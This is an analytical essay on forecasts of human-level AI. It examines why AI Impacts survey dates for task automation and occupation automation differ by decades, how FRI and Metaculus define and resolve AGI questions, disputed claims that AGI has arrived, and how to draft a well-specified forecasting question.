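The surveys ask each respondent about one of two events, chosen at random. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also ask whether machines could do the work, even if no one would use them for it.

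An occupation is either a large task or a collection of smaller ones, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labour (FAOL) should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but respondents in every survey put it at least 56 years later. The table shows the years by which they gave each event a 50 per cent chance of happening.

| Survey taken | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
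|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The last comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth survey. AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered it. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". About 10 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journals AI Impacts draws on.

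Eight years of AI progress, including the arrival of ChatGPT, made the forecast date for HLMI 19 years earlier. The wording of the question has a larger effect, since replacing "task" with "occupation" in the 2024 survey makes the date 56 years later.

### Testing the explanations

Random assignment rules out the simplest explanation, that more pessimistic people answered the FAOL question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says each question goes to a random share of respondents, and the 2023 groups were large, with 1,714 people answering about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

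The statistics don't explain the gap either. Grace and colleagues got a single date by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) uses the raw answers from 2023. Some respondents had given the number of years until a certain probability was reached, and others had given the probability within a certain number of years.

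| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The gap appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. It also appeared in 2016, when the median respondent in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gave 100 years for a 50 per cent chance of full automation of labour (FAOL).

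The same table shows another effect of wording. People asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance of HLMI said in 20 years, but people asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years said only 30 per cent. In the fitted results, HLMI is 17 years away by one method and 34 by the other. This difference is large for a change in the order of a question, but much smaller than the gap between tasks and occupations.

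Grace and colleagues point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Perhaps the FAOL group expected a war or a collapse to delay everything. In Adamczewski's figures, the average chance by 2051 was a little over 50 per cent for HLMI and 20 per cent for FAOL. To explain that gap, a disruption would have to prevent automation in about 60 per cent of the futures where it would otherwise have happened. By 2110, the chances were 80 and 50 per cent, and the share falls to about 38 per cent. But the chance that a permanent disruption has happened can't fall as time passes. The explanation therefore needs a setback that occurs in most futures before mid-century and then wears off in many of them, and it seems doubtful that hundreds of researchers had that in mind.

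Respondents may instead have ignored the instruction about feasibility and given the date when they expect machines to have actually taken the jobs. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds it hard to believe that anyone expects machines better than people at everything to sit unused for generations. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50 per cent chance by 2034. It gives a 50 per cent chance that AI would then take less than ten years to be doing half of those jobs in practice. It considers such adoption very hard, and notes that personal computers needed about 20 years. One person's guess about desk jobs can't settle the matter, but for adoption to explain the survey results, respondents would have to have assumed a delay several times as long.

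Another possible explanation for the extra decades is that people think of "tasks" as mental and of "occupations" as including manual work, which would also require capable robots. However, the 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to fold laundry within ten years. They also expected the full automation of AI research, which is mostly desk work, to come later than HLMI.

The order of the questions probably matters more. The FAOL group first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which would lead them to think of the hardest case. Most people in the HLMI group had just considered a few specific tasks, such as building a payment website, and respondents expected AI to be able to do most of these within ten years. AI Impacts could check this explanation by asking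 some people about FAOL without the list of jobs.

The word "task" may also suggest something self-contained, while "job" suggests vague responsibilities and clients who change their minds. Test results support this distinction, since in 2025 AI systems nearly matched experts on GDPval's well-described assignments but failed almost all of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. If respondents had this difference in mind, their answers make more sense than the logic of the definitions suggests, although "every task" should include vague tasks.

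These last two explanations fit the evidence best, but neither predicts a gap of 56 to 104 years, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes it. Part of the reason may be that forecasts for FAOL do not cluster around one date. Adamczewski found that one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100, while another gave probabilities near one. The median of 2116 falls between these groups and represents the views of few people in either.

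Adamczewski combined the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions into a single median date of 2073, partly because news reports mostly quote HLMI and leave out FAOL. This makes researchers seem to expect automation much sooner than the FAOL answers imply. His complaint is fair, but if the two groups were imagining different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either event. It seems better to quote both dates with the wording that produced them.

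### The 2050 median and its conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs another well-known series of surveys. It asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions and later measures how accurate they were, according to Insider.gr's Greek reprint of a Bloomberg article. Under FRI's demanding definition of AGI, the system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

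FRI's June 2026 page *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date for AGI of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Respondents gave these dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median probability for that was 80 per cent. If we treat the expert panel as one person, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, so "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is a misleading summary. The overall chance would reach 50 per cent at a later date, when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 per cent.

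The word "every" also makes this definition strict. A system that surpassed the best accountants, lawyers and programmers but was a mediocre psychotherapist would not count. The FRI date is therefore hard to compare with Astral Codex Ten's forecast of 2034, whose definition allows the system to fail at one knowledge-work job in ten.

FRI counts AGI as having arrived when most of the expert panel agrees that it exists. Nobody has to fund a giant exam, and the panel can consider evidence that no one foresaw in 2026. But forecasters have to predict what the experts will say as well as what machines will do, and the experts may apply the definition loosely.

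Another FRI question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asks what share of the panel will later choose each as the best match. Critics have pointed out that forecasters who expect very different futures could give the same answer. Suppose Ana sees a 60 per cent chance of changes so dramatic that everyone would choose "rapid", and a 40 per cent chance that nobody would. Ben is sure that progress will be borderline and that 60 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid". Both could answer 60 per cent. Ana could also answer 100 per cent, because that is the single most likely share. If the question instead asked for the probability that more than half the panel will choose "rapid", Ana would say 60 per cent and Ben nearly 100. FRI's AGI question already takes this form.

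The critics also object that a survey with a single wording can't show how much the wording matters. AI Impacts discovered its gap only because it asked about both tasks and occupations. FRI's advantage is its short-range questions. According to Portfolio, FRI's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median is 10 per cent. FRI can check those answers long before 2050 and see whose judgement deserves more weight.

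### A question with four criteria

Surveys can leave an event slightly vague, but a question that awards points to forecasters can't. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* opened in January 2020 with four criteria, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

- The system reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, the contest's award for text conversation.
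- It scores at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande. These questions ask what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to know that the trophy is too big.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using only images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
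- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explores all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

A single system has to do all four, and it must be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or describe what is happening in the game as it plays. This clause is meant to exclude four specialist programs bundled together. Nilsson's employment test is weaker because it allows such bundles.

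Metaculus later renamed the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which describes it much better. A machine could chat, resolve pronouns, pass a school exam and play one old game without being able to run a hospital. The old title led even careful readers to quote the result as a forecast of AGI. Some early forecasters may also have answered the title rather than the criteria.

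### How the evidence compares with the criteria

The evidence on conversation is weaker than it first looks. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges talk for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the person. When told to play a particular character, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the person 73 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36 per cent, so its success depended partly on playing a character. Five minutes is also far less than the half-hour that Muehlhauser assumed for a Loebner test. The Loebner contest has not taken place since 2019, so Metaculus has to guess what would have won it.

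Even a strictly worded test of this kind can be easier to pass than it looks. Metaculus's stricter Turing test uses expert judges and two-hour conversations. With five people and one machine, the machine passes if at least half the judges pick one of the people as the impostor. A judge guessing at random would pick the machine one time in six, so the machine could pass even if the judges identified it three times as often as they would by guessing.

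A forecast question can stay open because developers have lost interest in the test it relies on. Metaculus requires a score of 90 per cent on WinoGrande, and GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent, according to OpenAI's 2023 report. Much better models have since appeared and would very probably pass, but developers have largely moved on to harder benchmarks, so the question cannot resolve until someone runs WinoGrande on a newer model.

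The same report gave GPT-4 a score of 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 2016 75th percentile of 600. The limit on training data is harder to apply. In 2020 it was reasonable to imagine a developer training a system on selected mathematics problems and leaving out the SATs. Developers now train models on much of the public internet, where old exams are easy to find, and few could say with confidence that they had included fewer than ten SAT exams. The text doesn't specify whether the limit covers any exam in the training data, which would disqualify nearly every leading model, or only deliberate practice on past papers, in which case most would pass.

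Montezuma's Revenge was once notoriously hard for AI because a player has to do many things in the right order before earning any points. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames, and the successful game-playing programs of the late 2010s needed far more. A language model may have the advantage of having read walkthroughs that describe every room, since the criterion limits how long a system plays but not what it reads. The system would also have to explore all 24 rooms using only the screen and the standard controls, so a harness that gave it its exact position or the contents of the game's memory would break the rule.

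The "unified" clause is the hardest to apply. Suppose a chatbot writes a small program, trains it on the game for 90 hours, and then comments on the play. Someone could call this a single system using a tool, or two systems in a package. In 2020 the two were easy to tell apart, but AI agents now routinely write and run other programs.

### Who decides, and on what date

The Metaculus question resolves if someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, or if a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it could. A statement takes little effort, but developers have little reason to make one about a website's four tests. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice take a majority vote. This is sensible for a dispute next year, but it could fail for a question that stays open until 2200, because it depends on the author being available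 and willing.

The question resolves to the day on which the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the judges agree only later that it qualifies. For example, a panel meeting in 2028 could decide that a model from 2025 had met the criteria. Forecasters who had moved their estimates to later dates because no system seemed to have qualified would then lose points.

In July 2025, the median forecast from 1,663 forecasters on Metaculus was 2 May 2027, with a 25 per cent chance by 28 December 2025 and a 75 per cent chance by 9 May 2030. The question was still open on 26 July 2026, when Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave a median of 23 August 2028. That was almost 16 months later than the earlier median, although AI had improved greatly in the meantime.

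This doesn't mean that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI. If we spread the probability evenly between the published points, the 2025 forecast gave roughly a 36 per cent chance of a resolution before 26 July 2026. Removing that period and rescaling the rest moves the median to about the middle of 2029, which is later than the actual median. Forecasters seem to have thought that the event was getting closer, or that the judges were becoming more ready to recognise it, but they also had to allow for another year without a resolution.

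### The harder version

Metaculus also has a question about the "first general AI system", with a median of October 2032 on the same list. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, score 90 per cent on a set of interview-level programming problems, and be able to assemble a detailed model car. It must also average 90 per cent on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and score at least 75 per cent in every subject.

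The car requirement probably explains much of the four-year difference between the medians. A system could match people at every kind of desk work and still fail this requirement because it lacks dexterity, which matters to a factory owner but not to a law firm. A forecaster interested in intellectual work would do better to drop the requirement than to use the later date.

The MMLU requirement may be impossible to meet as written. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions it examined. If most of those are errors in the answer key, a virologist who answered every question correctly could not score the required 75 per cent. Metaculus could accept a corrected version of the test, but forecasters would then have to predict that decision as well as progress in AI.

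### The claim that AGI is already here

Some people think the event being forecast has already happened. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. They pointed out that no person masters every field, so general intelligence can't require it. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that GPT-6 Astra might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr. Gary Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI despite the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

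Researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, describes a poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews took in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 3.9 per cent thought it could never exist. With so few respondents, the true share who believe AGI already exists could easily be 14 or 30 per cent, even if the sample were random.

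"A wide range" has no threshold, so two researchers with identical beliefs about Astra could answer differently. The disagreement shrinks if we apply each definition separately.

| Definition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cybernews: a wide range of tasks at the level of a well-trained person | Arguable, because the range is not specified |
| Metaculus's "weakly general" system | Unresolved in July, and dependent on how one reads the rules |
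| Hendrycks battery: 100 per cent | Not shown, with 57 per cent for GPT-5 as the best published score |
| FRI: better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Almost certainly not met |
| HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than people | Not met |

The last two verdicts need only one counterexample each. OpenAI's longer research tasks may provide one, since the company's agents still fail at most of them without help and an excellent human researcher would presumably do better. Chen and his co-authors could accept this because they don't think general intelligence requires excellence at every task.

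The argument that machines have reached human-level intelligence is strongest against people who demand more of a machine than of any human. It is weaker on memory, because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage on the Hendrycks battery. A critic can therefore accept the modest standard and still deny that machines have met it. Newer systems may have closed some of the gap, but showing that would require testing their memory.

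### Drafting a question

Suppose a national training agency has to decide whether to keep paying people to retrain for office jobs. It wants to know when AI could do such work without supervision, and it has no interest in whether the machine resembles a mind. It might ask:

*Before 1 January 2033, will one AI system on general sale match ordinary workers in at least 16 of 20 office occupations?*

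Most of the work is in the conditions underneath.

| Choice | Decision |
|---|---|
| One number or several | A separate result for each occupation, because success at one may not predict success at another |
| Proxy | Paid work: 200 real assignments per occupation, half of which depend on something the worker learned in an earlier week |
| People | Workers with two to five years in the job, all from the agency's own country and paid a flat rate, with one drawn at random for each assignment |
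| Combining the results | A pass in 16 occupations, with no credit for being brilliant in the others |
| Checking the test | Employers supply the assignments after the developer has fixed the system, experts compare unlabelled work, and cheating counts as a loss |
| The system | The same product and harness in every occupation, at no more than the worker's pay |
| Settlement | An institute named in advance runs the test, and a panel of three with named substitutes rules on disputes |
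| Date | The day the system went on sale, provided that testing starts within six months |

The question still has to define "match" as a number. If ties count as half a win, a system exactly as good as the workers would win 50 per cent of comparisons on average. A pass mark of 50 per cent would be too high, because this system would fall below it by chance in about half the occupations and would pass 16 or more only 0.6 per cent of the time. With a pass mark of 45 per cent, it would have about a 92 per cent chance of passing each occupation and a 98 per cent chance of passing at least 16, if the results are independent. A system whose true win rate is 40 per cent would pass any one occupation about 7 per cent of the time and would almost never pass 16.

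The question could still fail in several ways:

- **Nobody pays for the test.** If each assignment takes a worker seven hours, the 4,000 assignments take 28,000 hours. At $50 an hour that is $1.4 million, and three graders spending an hour on each comparison add $600,000. If the money doesn't appear, the question should be void, since a "no" would reward people for predicting a lack of funds.
- **Developers train for the list.** A system could become good at exactly these 20 jobs. The agency could publish 60 occupations and draw 20 by lot when testing starts.
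- **The workers rely on AI too.** By 2032 few office workers may be used to doing the job without it. If the rules forbid AI, the workers will look worse than they are. If the rules allow it, the test partly compares AI with itself.
- **The best system is not on sale.** A developer may keep it for internal use, or a government may restrict it. The answer would then be "no" even though the ability exists.
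- **The results are not independent.** If graders dislike one habit of the system's writing, it could lose in every occupation at once, and the 98 per cent would be far too high.
- **Rare disasters don't show up.** If the system makes a ruinous mistake once in 500 assignments, a test of 200 has a 67 per cent chance of containing none. An employer with thousands of assignments a year would meet several, and might reasonably keep the human workers after the question had resolved "yes".
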